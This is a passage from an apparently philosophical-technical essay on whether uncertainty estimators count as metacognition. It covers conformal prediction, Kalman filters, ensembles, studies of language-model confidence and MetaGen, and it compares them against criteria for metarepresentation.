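Suppose a model estimates the water level in a tank from photographs. Its errors on 19 calibration photographs are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 19 cm, and the engineer accepts a 10% chance that the prediction set misses the true level. Since (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, the cut-off is the 18th smallest error, 18 cm. If the model then predicts 102 cm for a new photograph, the prediction set runs from 84 to 120 cm.

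Every interval is the prediction plus or minus 18 cm, whether the photograph is sharp or nearly black. This simple version therefore gives even less information about a particular input than an ensemble does.

The calibration part can be small, but an error rate of 10% needs at least nine examples for the cut-off to be finite. With five examples, the position is 6 × 0.9 = 5.4, which rounds up to 6, but there are only five errors. The cut-off is then infinite, and the set contains every number.

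### Why the guarantee holds

If X is a new input, Y its correct answer and C(X) the prediction set, the guarantee is

P(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

If no two scores are equal, the coverage probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the sets are not needlessly wide.

The guarantee depends on the assumption of exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new example is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, and so do cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card affects which ones can follow. Hourly readings from a slowly filling tank do not meet it, because later readings tend to be higher.

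To prove the coverage guarantee, we rank the new photograph's error together with the 19 calibration errors. Since any of the 20 photographs could equally well have come last, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. The interval contains the true level whenever the rank is 18 or lower, which has probability 18/20, or exactly 90%.

The coverage guarantee holds even if the model is poor. If the model made its predictions at random, the calibration errors would be large and the intervals wide, but 90% of the intervals would still contain the true level. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) makes the same point about the score. If the scores are random noise, each set is a random selection of answers, large enough to include the right one at the chosen rate but otherwise useless.

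The 90% is an average over both the calibration examples the engineer might have drawn and new inputs. An engineer who happens to draw 19 easy photographs gets a cut-off that is too small and uses it for all later inputs. When no scores tie, the long-run coverage from one calibration draw follows a known distribution, which Angelopoulos and Bates credit to the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk. With 19 examples and a 10% error rate, about one draw in twelve leads to coverage below 80%. With 1,000 examples, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%.

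### Wider sets for harder inputs

The engineer can make the width depend on the input by dividing each error by a measure of how difficult the input is. Angelopoulos and Bates list the variance across an ensemble and the variance under dropout among the possible measures.

Suppose the measure is the standard deviation of an ensemble's predictions, and the 18th smallest of the 19 ratios is 2.5. A clear photograph whose predictions have a standard deviation of 2 cm gets an interval of plus or minus 5 cm, and a murky one with a standard deviation of 8 cm gets plus or minus 20 cm. The guarantee is unchanged, because the ranking argument works for any score.

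Calibration also corrects for the arbitrary scale of the ensemble's disagreement. If every standard deviation doubled, every ratio would halve, the cut-off would fall to 1.25, and the intervals would stay the same.

Conformal calibration only partly corrects errors that all the networks share. If the networks are all 8 cm off and the engineer calibrates them against an accurate gauge, the ratios of error to spread are large and the cut-off rises. But the interval is still narrowest where the networks agree most, so it may miss the truth when they confidently agree on a wrong answer.

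When the answer is a label, a common score is one minus the probability that the classifier gives to that label. With a cut-off of 0.7, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 30%. Consider three photographs of animals:

| Probabilities the classifier gives to four labels | Labels with at least 30% | Labels added until the total reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 6%, 3%, 1% | 1 | 2 |
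| 45%, 40%, 10%, 5% | 2 | 3 |
| 29%, 28%, 25%, 18% | 0 | 4 |

The last column uses another score, adaptive prediction sets, which adds labels from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a cut-off, here 95%. The first score gives the smallest sets on average, according to Angelopoulos and Bates, but tends to cover hard groups of inputs too rarely and easy ones too often.

### Empty sets

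On the hardest photograph, one score produces a set containing every label and the other produces an empty set, although both scores come from the same classifier and can have the same guarantee. We need to know which score produced a set before we can treat its size as a measure of uncertainty.

The 90% is the share of sets that contain the true label over the long run, not the probability that a particular set does. An observer can see, for example, that an empty set is wrong and that a set with every label is right.

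In *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021), almost 19% of the sets on a breast-cancer dataset were empty and none contained both labels, so every set that covered the true label contained only that label. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) gives a reason to keep the empty sets. If the error rate is 20% and 20% of the sets are empty, the empty sets, which always count as errors, use up nearly all the allowed errors, so most of the remaining predictions are probably correct.

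Engineers can fill empty prediction sets with the most probable label, as *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024) does. This preserves the coverage guarantee because adding a label to a set never removes the correct one.

Empty sets can also be informative about a single input. As the error rate rises, the set shrinks, and the error rate at which it becomes empty is called the prediction's credibility. A credibility of 2% means that even the best-fitting label fits the input worse than about 98% of the calibration examples fit their correct labels, which suggests that the input is unusual.

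For numerical answers, the distance score never produces an empty set, since the prediction itself always scores zero. Other scores can, including one used with models that predict a range, such as the 5th to the 95th percentile. This score is how far the answer lies outside the range, with negative values for answers inside. If the ranges were too wide on the calibration data, the cut-off may be negative, and the method shrinks every range. With a cut-off of −3, a range of 90 to 110 becomes 93 to 107, but a range of 100 to 104 would have to run from 103 to 101, so the set is empty. *Nested conformal prediction and quantile out-of-bag ensemble methods* (2019) reports that this occasionally happened in experiments with a related method.

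### Coverage on average and coverage for each input

Conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, which means coverage on average over inputs. Conditional coverage is much stronger and requires the prediction set to have a 90% chance of containing the right answer for each input.

Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate the difference between marginal and conditional coverage with a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. If the sets always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B, marginal coverage is exactly 90%. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) describes a predictor that is wrong for 10% of men and no women, and notes that both men and women could object to calling its error rate 5%.

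The difference matters for comparisons with metacognition because a monkey deciding whether to skip a trial needs to know its chance of being right on that trial. If it knew only its average accuracy over all trials, it would have no basis for answering some and skipping others.

### Why no method can cover every input

Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman showed that no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage without assumptions about the data. Vovk's paper contains a version of this result, and *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates and extends it.

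Their running example is a doctor who tells patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Suppose a method returns a fall of 10 to 15 points for one exact combination of age, weight and other measurements. A second population could be identical except that patients almost exactly like this one have a fall of 100 points. If such patients are one in a billion, a study of a thousand people will almost certainly include none of them. The data would then look the same in both populations, so the method would return the same interval, which is wrong in the second.

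A method that guarantees 90% coverage for every input in every population must therefore include 100 in its interval at least 90% of the time. The same argument works for any other number. Vovk proves that the set must be infinitely long with probability at least 90%. When the answer is a label, the set must contain at least 90% of all labels on average.

Barber and colleagues point out that a method can satisfy the requirement by ignoring the data and returning the set of all numbers with 90% probability and the empty set otherwise. This gives exactly 90% coverage for each input, but the sets contain no information about the outcome.

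The theorem doesn't apply to inputs that can recur exactly. If the only input is a blood group, the engineer can calibrate on patients with the same group and ignore the others. Barber and colleagues also examined a question the theorem leaves open, whether a method could guarantee coverage for every reasonably large group of patients even if it can't do so for each patient.

A crude way to get at least 90% coverage in every group that makes up a tenth or more of the population, however we define the group, is to ask for 99% coverage overall. Even if all the errors fall on one such group, they make up 1% of the population and therefore at most 10% of the group. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better than this kind of solution in average interval length. If the errors are normally distributed, going from 90% to 99% coverage makes the intervals 57% longer. For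 groups that make up one in a hundred people, the intervals must be twice as long as at 90%. Coverage of 99% also needs at least 99 calibration examples, so the 19 photographs would not be enough.

Coverage can still be guaranteed within groups named in advance. Vovk's conditional predictors do this by using a separate cut-off for each group. This takes more data, since a group that makes up a tenth of the population would contribute only about two of 19 calibration examples, and it needs nine. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) generalises the idea from groups to a chosen class of functions of the input. If the class contains only a constant function, the guarantee is ordinary marginal coverage, and richer classes bring it closer to conditional coverage.

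Engineers can also measure how far a predictor is from conditional coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest grouping the sets by size and reporting the lowest coverage of any group. A predictor that returns any empty sets scores zero if those sets form their own group. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) proposes other measures and argues that some existing ones are prone to misleading results.

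### Learning from hits and misses

An ordinary split predictor never checks its sets against later outcomes, and its guarantee lapses if the data stop being exchangeable. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed an adaptive variant for cases in which the correct answer arrives after each prediction. It replaces the fixed error rate with a working rate that changes after every outcome:

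new rate = old rate + γ × (target − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the set did not contain the answer and 0 if it did, and γ is the step size. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.009 and a hit raises it by 0.001. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the working rate is stable when one set in ten misses.

Suppose the 19 calibration errors stay the same and the working rate starts at 0.1. A miss lowers the rate to 0.091. The position becomes 20 × 0.909 = 18.18, which rounds up to 19, so the intervals widen from 18 to 19 cm on each side. They stay that wide until nine hits bring the rate back to 0.1. Six misses in a row, starting from 0.1, would lower the rate to 0.046. The rule would then require the 20th smallest error, but there are only 19, so the next set would contain every number.

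Gibbs and Candès prove that the share of misses approaches the target on any sequence of data, even one chosen by an opponent. The proof works because the working rate stays within fixed bounds. Once it falls below zero, the set contains every possible outcome, so the next outcome must be a hit and the rate rises. Once it exceeds one, the set is empty, so the next outcome must be a miss and the rate falls. Each hit or miss moves the rate by a known amount, so the bounds on the rate also limit how far the number of misses can be from its target. With the settings above, the number of misses never differs from a tenth of the predictions by more than 91. The miss rate can therefore reach about 19% over the first 1,000 predictions, but at most 10.9% over 10,000.

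Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of stock prices, with a step size of 0.005 and a forecasting model refitted to the latest 1,250 trading days, about five years. They also ran the procedure with the error rate fixed at 10%. During the 2008 financial crisis, the fixed version failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive version stayed near its target. They highlight four of the twelve stocks they tested, chosen because the fixed version clearly failed on them. The adaptive version did well on all twelve.

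If the step size is too small, the method behaves almost like the fixed version, and if it is too large, the sets swing between too narrow and too wide.

### The cost of correcting for luck

Adaptation has a drawback even when the data distribution doesn't change. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) studies a version that directly raises the cut-off after a miss and lowers it after a hit. When the data are independent and come from a fixed distribution, the ideal cut-off is constant. An ordinary split predictor that keeps adding new examples to its calibration data gets steadily closer to that ideal, but an adaptive cut-off with a constant step size never settles, because every outcome moves it.

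If an ideal predictor had a 10% chance of missing each time, its number of misses over a million predictions would typically differ from the expected 100,000 by about 300. To keep this difference below 91 forever, the method has to correct for luck by changing sets that were already right. After a lucky run of hits, it narrows them even though the data have not changed.

Gui and colleagues asked how strict a limit on the number of misses can be before it does this kind of harm. Their limits grow in proportion to T^(1 − β), where T is the number of predictions, so a larger β is stricter. In one of their settings, the number of misses in the first 10,000 predictions may differ from 1,000 by up to about 315 if β is 0.3, 50 if it is 0.5 and 8 if it is 0.7. Chance alone typically produces a difference of 30.

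They prove that, for values of β up to 0.5 but no higher, a method can respect the limit on every possible sequence and still approach the ideal predictor on unchanging data at the same rate as ordinary split conformal prediction.

The method that achieves this returns the ordinary split conformal set, with two exceptions. If one more miss would break the limit, it returns every possible answer, and if one more hit would break the limit, it returns the empty set. In 500 simulated runs of 250,000 predictions each, it hardly ever needed these exceptions when β was 0.3. The adaptive method, with step sizes that shrink over time, was further from the ideal predictor than this method at all three values of β tested.

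Their standard counts how often a method and the ideal predictor disagree about whether the answer is in the set, so it doesn't measure how wide the sets are. That matters most when the data do change. If the ordinary sets began to miss half the time, the misses would soon reach the limit, and roughly four sets in five would have to contain every possible answer until the calibration data reflected the change. Long-run coverage would still be correct. Gui and colleagues list as an open problem how to keep the sets informative while the data drift.

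## Whether the number is about the estimator or about the world

An estimator's number meets the metarepresentation criterion only if it represents one of the system's own representations, and not only something in the world, such as the water in a tank.

The Kalman filter shows how hard it can be to decide whether a number is about the estimator or about the world. After three gauge readings, the tank filter has an estimate of 101.36 cm and a P of 1.64, which corresponds to a typical error of 1.28 cm. P can be interpreted as the spread of the levels the water might be at, in which case the filter represents the level as probably between 98.9 and 103.9 cm, a claim about the tank. P can also be interpreted as the expected squared error of the estimate, in which case the filter represents its own estimate as probably less than 2.5 cm off, a claim about one of its states.

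If the filter's model is right and the noise is normal, both interpretations give the same number. The estimate is then the average of the levels still possible given the gauge readings, and the spread of those levels around their average equals the expected squared error of the estimate. We therefore can't tell from the value of P in a running filter which of the two it represents.

The spread of possible levels and the estimate's expected squared error differ when the estimate is not the best one available. Suppose an engineer sets the gain for the first reading to 0.2 instead of 0.556. The reading of 103 cm now moves the estimate from 100 to 100.6 cm instead of 101.67 cm. The evidence about the tank is the same, so the spread is still 2.22, but the expected squared error rises to 3.36.

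The filter does better at the next reading if it uses the expected error instead of the spread. Adding the drift of 1 gives 4.36 for the expected error and 3.22 for the spread, which lead to gains of 0.52 and 0.45. The expected squared error after the next reading is 2.09 with the first gain and 2.13 with the second. This small difference favours the interpretation on which P is about the estimate, because the best gain depends on how wrong the estimate is. However, a standard filter always uses the best gain its settings allow, so the difference never shows up in normal operation.

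### How use could determine what a signal represents

Philosophers have the same problem with signals in the brain, and one answer is that what a signal represents depends on how the rest of the system uses it. Shea's *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (online 2012, in print 2014) gives the best-known argument of this kind.

A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. In the simplest learning model, the animal has an expected reward V for each action. After receiving a reward r, it replaces V with V + α(r − V), where α is a learning rate. If it expected 5 drops of juice and got 8, the error is 3, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the expectation rises to 5.3.

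Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found a signal like this in the dopamine neurons of monkeys. The neurons fired more when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a cue reliably preceded the juice by about a second, they responded to the cue instead, and they fired less than usual if the juice then didn't come. The review *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* reports general agreement that such errors drive learning, but much controversy about how the brain computes them.

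Shea counts a signal as metarepresentational if the conditions under which it is correct concern the content of another representation. A blog post named after his paper, *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), illustrates this with a price tag. A remark that the tag came from a dot-matrix printer is about its form, but a remark that it shows a lower price than last week is about its content. Shea thinks the dopamine signal resembles the second remark. It represents that the expected reward differs from the reward received, and by how much, and it also has the force of an instruction to raise or lower the expectation in proportion. The expectations become more accurate only if the signal matches the real difference, so this content explains why the learning works.

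Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, extend the argument to predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and revises its models when the predictions fail. They rely on teleosemantics, which explains a signal's content by the functions of its sender and receiver. The receiver has to bring about some effect, but its success depends on a state it can't observe. If adjusting its behaviour to the signal helps it succeed, the signal must bear some relation to that state, and this relation is the signal's content. In a hierarchy of models, a lower model sends a prediction error to a higher one, which uses it to revise its predictions. The error's content is therefore that the prediction was wrong by a certain amount.

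Pain and Mann are committed to this only if the brain really contains such hierarchies. But under their theory, a device can acquire its function through explicit design as well as evolution or learning, so the theory can apply to machines.

They also consider the objection that their account makes ordinary representations depend on metarepresentations, which seems backwards. They reply that a model gets its content from its resemblance to the world, perhaps from some structure present at birth, and that error signals only keep it accurate. A Kalman filter is similar, since its estimate is already about the tank before the first reading arrives.

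In *Shannon + Friston = Content*, Figdor accepts that prediction errors are about something but denies that they are representations, classing them instead as evaluations, which have a different function and different standards. Figdor draws on Brian Skyrms's theory that a signal's content is the change it makes to the probabilities of different states. If fire and rain were equally likely and smoke raises the probability of fire to 90%, the smoke's content is the rise from 50% to 90% for fire and the matching fall for rain. Peter Godfrey-Smith objected that a receiver needs to know how likely fire is now, not how much the probability has changed. Figdor thinks this objection overlooks that efficient communication depends on leaving out redundant information.

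### From dopamine to the four estimators

The Kalman update, x = x⁻ + K(z − x⁻), has the same form as the learning rule for rewards, so the closest match to Shea's signal is the innovation, z − x⁻, not P. An innovation of 3 cm means the filter's prediction was 3 cm below the gauge reading, and the filter raises its estimate in proportion. The innovation alone gives no information about the water level, but the filter already has its prediction and needs nothing more. If Shea is right about dopamine, it is hard to see how the innovation could fail his test. If Figdor is right, the innovation fails the criterion as worded, but so does the dopamine signal.

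P corresponds to the learning rate, since it helps determine how far each correction goes. To apply Shea's reasoning to P, we ask what must be true of P for the corrections to work best. The calculation with the poor gain shows that P must equal the expected squared error of the filter's own prediction. On this approach P is a metarepresentation, although the argument relies on a situation that never arises in a standard filter.

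The philosopher Frances Egan would not expect any fact to settle whether P is about the filter or the world. In *Content is pragmatic*, she criticizes the general theory of content that Shea later developed in *Representation in Cognitive Science*. She argues that the theory yields determinate contents only by appeal to pragmatic considerations, and that explanations in cognitive science don't strictly need contents at all. Shea counts this among the main challenges to the theory. If Egan is right, a navigator may treat P as the spread of places where a ship could be, and an engineer debugging the filter may treat it as the filter's error, without either being mistaken. The metarepresentation criterion would then give no definite answer for the Kalman filter, which is a serious defect in a test.

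Ensemble disagreement compares the contents of several representations, such as five estimates of a water level. It compares them only with each other, whereas the dopamine signal compares an expectation with the reward that actually came. By itself, the spread represents at most that the answers differ, but a downstream rule can give it more content. If the rule passes photographs with a large spread to a person, it works to the extent that the spread correlates with errors in the averaged answer, so on the use-based approach the spread represents the likely size of those errors. If the rule instead chooses which photographs to label for further training, it works because the spread is largest where a label would teach the networks most, so the same number would have a different content.

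The approach can also imply that a signal has no content. In Osband's example of a dropout network with a single weight, the spread stays the same however much data the network has seen. A rule that collected more data wherever the spread was large would go on collecting forever, and any success it had could not be due to a relation between the spread and missing data. So the spread doesn't represent the network's ignorance at all, even inaccurately.

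The conformal cut-off is a clearer case because conformal prediction calculates it from the model's errors on examples with known answers. An interval of plus or minus 18 cm works as intended only if the model's errors are usually below 18 cm. So the cut-off represents how wrong the model's answers tend to be, but not how wrong a particular answer is.

Peters and Azimi Asrari (2025), in *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty*, propose that brains have both an estimate of how unreliable a representation is at the moment and a learned expectation of how unreliable such representations usually are. They suggest that the brain combines the two into the uncertainty that people report, much as a Bayesian combines evidence with a prior. They cite a study in which people's mistaken expectations about the noise in their central and peripheral vision could explain why their confidence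 didn't match their performance.

These estimators tend to have only one of the two kinds of number. An ensemble's spread estimates the error on the current input, while a conformal predictor's cut-off and the standard Kalman filter's error covariance, P, describe the error to expect over many cases. A conformal predictor that scales its intervals by an ensemble's spread has both.

### Signals that respond to actual errors

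The adaptive variants fit Shea's argument better than the standard estimators do. The miss signal in adaptive conformal prediction is correct only if an earlier representation, the last prediction set, was false, so it meets Shea's condition as directly as the dopamine signal does.

An adaptive Kalman filter goes one level higher. If its squared innovations are larger than it predicted, it has underestimated the size of its own prediction errors. If P represents the accuracy of the estimate, then this mismatch represents the inaccuracy of P, which makes it a representation of a representation of a representation. Since this takes only a few lines of code, the number of levels in a system is evidently a poor guide to its sophistication.

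The philosopher Cameron Buckner gives a reason to think that adaptation matters for content. On his account, a mental state's content depends on the agent's own ability to detect, through prediction errors, that it has misrepresented the world. A standard filter can detect errors in its estimate this way, but not errors in P, because the innovations never change P. In an adaptive filter, innovations can correct P, so on Buckner's approach P has a better claim there to represent the filter's accuracy.

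But detecting errors depends on having good evidence of them. An adaptive filter with a jammed gauge would correct P in the wrong direction. This failure does not show that the filter lacks a metarepresentation, because a metarepresentation can be false, just as a first-order representation can.

### Perner's challenge

An uncertainty signal that varies from one input to the next may still represent only the input. Josef Perner makes this objection, which Langland-Hassan calls "Perner's Challenge". Suppose a monkey must touch the longest of nine lines and opts out when the two longest are nearly equal. A transfer test can rule out a learned rule about lines, but Perner replies that the monkey may simply judge that a trial is hard, and this judgement would carry over to new stimuli just as well as a sense of uncertainty would.

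Judging that a room is hot depends on a person's body, and judging that someone is attractive depends on the observer's tastes, yet both are judgements about the world. So a monkey's judgement that a trial is hard could also be about the world, even though it depends on the monkey's own abilities. Langland-Hassan finds no answer to this objection in Proust's work. If difficulty is a cue in the environment, the existing experiments break one of Hampton's rules for testing metacognition, which Proust accepts. If it isn't, someone has to explain how difficulty differs from the heat of a room.

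Perner's interpretation fits the Kalman filter's P well. P depends on the drift, the gauge's noise and the number of readings, which together determine how hard it is for any filter to estimate the water level. P could therefore represent how hard the tank is to track.

Perner's interpretation also fits an ensemble in which every member gives each label a 50% chance, since everyone should assign those chances to a fair coin. But disagreement between members depends on their training. An ensemble trained on nighttime photographs may agree about a dark photograph, while one trained only on daytime photographs disagrees about it. The photograph can't be both hard and easy, so the disagreement could at most represent that the photograph is hard for this ensemble.

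Perner could say that this is no different from a room being hot for one person and cool for another. But whether a room is too hot for someone depends on its temperature and their body, not on the accuracy of any representation, while whether a photograph is hard for an ensemble depends on whether the ensemble is likely to get it wrong. By Shea's test, judging that a photograph is hard for the ensemble is at least close to metarepresentation, because whether the judgement is correct depends on the accuracy of other representations. This reply works only if the signal's use depends on what is hard for this particular system. If every observer found the same trials hard, nothing would distinguish difficulty for the monkey from difficulty in general.

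If an engineer raises the dropout rate but keeps the photograph and the weights the same, the spread will usually grow. The increase reflects neither how hard the photograph is nor how much the network has learned.

A conformal predictor contains both kinds of representation. Its output, an interval from 84 to 120 cm, is a claim about the tank and therefore first-order. So is a set of two labels, which means that the animal in the photograph may be either of two species. Perner's interpretation suits these outputs well, but it doesn't suit the cut-off, which is the same for every photograph. The cut-off could conceivably represent how hard the photographs are in general, but if the engineer switched to a worse model and kept the same photographs, the cut-off would have to rise for the predictor to keep its coverage.

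### One source of evidence or two

The distinction between first-order and second-order accounts of confidence gives a more formal way to apply the criterion. In *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, Fleming and Daw (2017) consider a person deciding whether a pattern is moving left or right. The person's brain receives a noisy sample of evidence, centred on +1 for rightward motion and −1 for leftward motion.

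In a first-order model, the same sample determines both the answer and the confidence. The person answers "right" if the sample is positive. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a sample of 0.5 gives a confidence of 73% and a sample of 0.05 gives 52%. Confidence never falls below 50%, because the person would have answered "left" if the evidence favoured left. Such a system can therefore never rate its own answer as probably wrong.

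In a second-order model, one sample determines the answer and another serves to judge it. The judging process also takes into account which answer the person gave, how noisy each sample is and how closely the two are correlated. Suppose the samples are independent, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the person has answered "right":

| Second sample | Confidence in "right" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 84% |
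| −1 | 42% |
| −2 | 9% |

In the first row the second sample is uninformative, so the confidence equals the person's accuracy. In the other two rows the confidence is below 50%, so the system has detected a probable error. The calculation would be the same for judging another person's answer. If the two samples are perfectly correlated and equally noisy, the model reduces to the first-order one and can no longer detect errors.

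Fleming and Daw also describe a postdecisional model, in which evidence about the world continues to accumulate after the answer. This model can detect errors too, so people's ability to notice their own mistakes counts against the first-order model but doesn't show that the second-order one is right. A better test is whether giving an answer affects confidence. It should in the second-order model, because the answer carries information about the sample that produced it.

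In an experiment that Fleming and Daw cite, people judged whether a word was the solution to an anagram. Those who answered before rating their confidence were better at telling their correct answers from their wrong ones than those who rated it first, as the second-order model predicts. Ratings were also lower after an answer, which the model predicts too, but the difference was not statistically significant. Fleming and Daw made these predictions before they learned of the data. They claim only that second-order computation may explain confidence in some cases.

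A standard Kalman filter doesn't fit the first-order model, because its estimate and error variance P don't come from one variable. It doesn't fit the second-order model either, because P doesn't depend on any evidence about whether the estimate is right. The filter becomes postdecisional when an engineer adds a check on the innovations, the differences between readings and predictions. A reading 12 cm from the prediction is later evidence about the tank, and it can show that the earlier estimate was probably wrong. The filter doesn't have to infer how it reached its estimate, because it already has the estimate and its variance.

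An ensemble's averaged probabilities are first-order, because the highest one determines both the label and the confidence. Disagreement among the members is an additional quantity, but it doesn't allow the ensemble to detect its own errors in Fleming and Daw's sense, because the average already includes every member's evidence and none is left over to favour a different answer.

An engineer could turn the ensemble into a second-order system by using one member to answer and the others to judge its answer. If the first network chose label A and the other four strongly favoured B, the system could flag A as probably wrong. The more mistakes the members share, the fewer this check can detect. The passes of a dropout network share their weights, so they would probably be even worse at detecting one another's mistakes.

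A conformal predictor that builds prediction sets from a classifier's probabilities is also first-order. Even an empty set gives no reason to prefer another label to the classifier's first choice. The adaptive version can detect that a set was wrong, but only because someone supplies the correct answer.

### Evidence from language models

Recent experiments have applied the same distinction to language models. The analogue of a first-order signal is the probability a model gives to the words of its answer. If the model always chooses the most probable words, that signal can't favour a different answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) suggests that if the confidence a model states in words reflects more than these probabilities, the model performs something like a second-order computation.

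Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, looked for this in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The model answered 7,227 trivia questions and stated its confidence. They then showed it each answer and asked whether the answer was correct. It accepted 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so it detected some errors but missed most of them.

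They measured how well different signals predicted these verdicts, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among the wrong answers, the word probabilities scored 0.481, the stated confidence scored 0.737, and a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity just after the answer scored 0.958. When the model changed a wrong answer, this activity also weakly predicted whether the new answer would be correct, with a score of 0.614, while the best combination of outward signals did no better than chance.

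These results are evidence against a purely first-order account. They are weaker evidence for a second-order account over a postdecisional one, because a postdecisional account also allows a system to detect its errors. The highest scores are for predicting the model's own verdicts, which were often wrong.

Three months later, much of the same group reported evidence in the other direction. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), the models made simple judgements about images, such as which of two patches had the higher contrast. The difference between the scores of the two possible answers behaved like a single variable that was sufficient for both the choice and the confidence. As the images became easier, this difference grew when the models were right and shrank when they were wrong. When the models could abstain,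 most of the answers they declined had small differences, and their accuracy on the rest was close to perfect. The full pattern disappeared in complex visual reasoning.

We can't use that pattern to choose between the accounts, however, because Fleming and Daw showed that first-order, postdecisional and second-order models all produce it. The study does show that a first-order signal can be enough for a system to abstain well.

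### When a separate judge helps

A second-order system is useful only if the judge can improve on the answerer's own confidence. Gollakota, Gopalan and Karan (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, worked out when this is possible for a machine. Suppose a classifier gives 80% confidence to every answer, and is right on 95% of daytime photographs and 65% of an equal number of night-time ones. Its confidence is correct on average, but a second predictor that uses brightness can estimate the error rate at 5% by day and 35% by night, which is more accurate than the 20% implied by the classifier's confidence.

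The second predictor has an advantage only because the classifier is miscalibrated within each group. A predictor is multicalibrated if its probabilities are accurate within each of a large collection of groups, not just overall. Gollakota and colleagues prove that an error predictor can improve on the classifier's own estimate if and only if the classifier is not multicalibrated. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) applies this result to classifiers that abstain, and links the quality of their abstentions to how well they can predict their own errors.

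A separate judge can add something only if it has new evidence or the answerer has used its evidence badly. This undermines the idea that a second-order system is always more advanced than a first-order one. If a classifier with one variable were perfectly multicalibrated, a second-order judge with the same inputs would have nothing to add, even though the judge is the one that resembles self-evaluation.

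### Learning how another system goes wrong

None of the standard estimators has a model of the kinds of mistake it tends to make. *Learning a metacognition for object perception* (Berke, Belledonne and Jara-Ettinger, 2020) presents MetaGen, a program that learns such a model for an object detector (a system that lists the objects in an image). MetaGen doesn't need the correct answers or access to the detector's internal workings.

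MetaGen estimates how often the detector misses each kind of object and how often it reports one that isn't there. MetaGen receives the detector's reports on several views of each scene and assumes that objects don't appear or vanish between views. If the detector reports a cone in all three views of a scene, a cylinder in two and a sphere in one, the scene probably contains a cone and a cylinder but no sphere. MetaGen then raises its estimates of how often the detector misses cylinders and how often it reports spheres that aren't there.

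These estimates can lead to a different conclusion than a majority vote over the reports. Suppose the detector reports a sphere in half of the views when there is none, and misses the sphere in a tenth of the views when there is one. If it reports a sphere in three of five views, the majority vote is that there is one. But this result is about four times as likely when there is no sphere, so if both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the scene contains a sphere is only 19%.

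Berke and colleagues tested MetaGen on 35,000 simulated detectors, each of which processed 75 scenes. After 40 scenes, the average squared error of its estimates had fallen from 0.011 to 0.0018 for invented objects and 0.0033 for missed ones. Its accuracy in identifying the objects present had also risen, from 76.6% to 84.9%. When it went back over the scenes with its final estimates, it reached 85.6%, compared with 80.3% for a majority vote. A version that couldn't update its beliefs about the detector reached 80.7%, so most of the gain came from what MetaGen had learned about the detector. At one high noise level, MetaGen was right 58.9% of the time, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote.

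A follow-up, *MetaCOG* (2021), applied the approach to three modern neural object detectors as well as to simulated ones. It also learned without feedback, using assumptions about how objects behave, and it removed objects the detectors had wrongly reported and added ones they had missed. The paper describes the work as a proof of concept.

Perner's challenge is weak against MetaGen, which represents the objects in the scene separately from the detector's error rates. When the detector reports a sphere that isn't there, the error can't be attributed to a hard object in the scene. But the detector is a separate program, so MetaGen represents its own errors only if we count the two programs as one system. We also have to decide whether a conformal predictor and the model it calibrates count as one system.

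An adaptive Kalman filter that estimates R resembles MetaGen in that it estimates the water level and the noise of its gauge together, from the gauge's readings alone, using assumptions about how water levels change. If MetaGen has learned a metacognition for the detector, the adaptive filter seems to have learned a very simple one for the gauge. Berke and colleagues treat the detector as a black box too, which weakens the objection that a gauge is an instrument and its readings are not cognition.

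### Three versions of the criterion

Whether the estimators meet the metarepresentation criterion depends on the kind of representation the criterion requires. Shea's non-conceptual version requires only a state whose correctness depends on the content or accuracy of another representation. Kanai and colleagues' process version requires a representation of how the system gets from its input to its answer. Carruthers and Perner's conceptual version requires concepts of mental states.

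| Signal | Non-conceptual version | Process version |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman error covariance | Meets it if use determines content | Excluded |
| Kalman innovation | Meets it unless prediction errors are only evaluations | Excluded |
| Ensemble disagreement | Meets it only with a suitable downstream rule | Excluded |
| Dropout spread | The same, if the spread also tracks what the network has learned | Excluded |
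| Conformal cut-off | Meets it if the model is part of the system | Excluded |
| MetaGen's error rates | Meet it if the detector is part of the system | Partly meet it |

MetaGen partly meets the process version because its error rates describe how the detector turns scenes into reports, but they don't describe any of the steps in between.

The conceptual version excludes everything in the table, along with the dopamine signal. MetaGen comes closest, because it can apply its two kinds of error to any detector that lists objects, much as a person can apply the concept of a mistake to anyone's beliefs. But it can't apply them to anything else, such as a wrong estimate of a water level, and it can use them only in the inference its designers gave it.

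## Whether the estimate controls anything, and how flexibly

An estimator can represent its own accuracy with a number that has no effect on anything. It meets the criterion of behavioural control only if changing that number changes what the system does.

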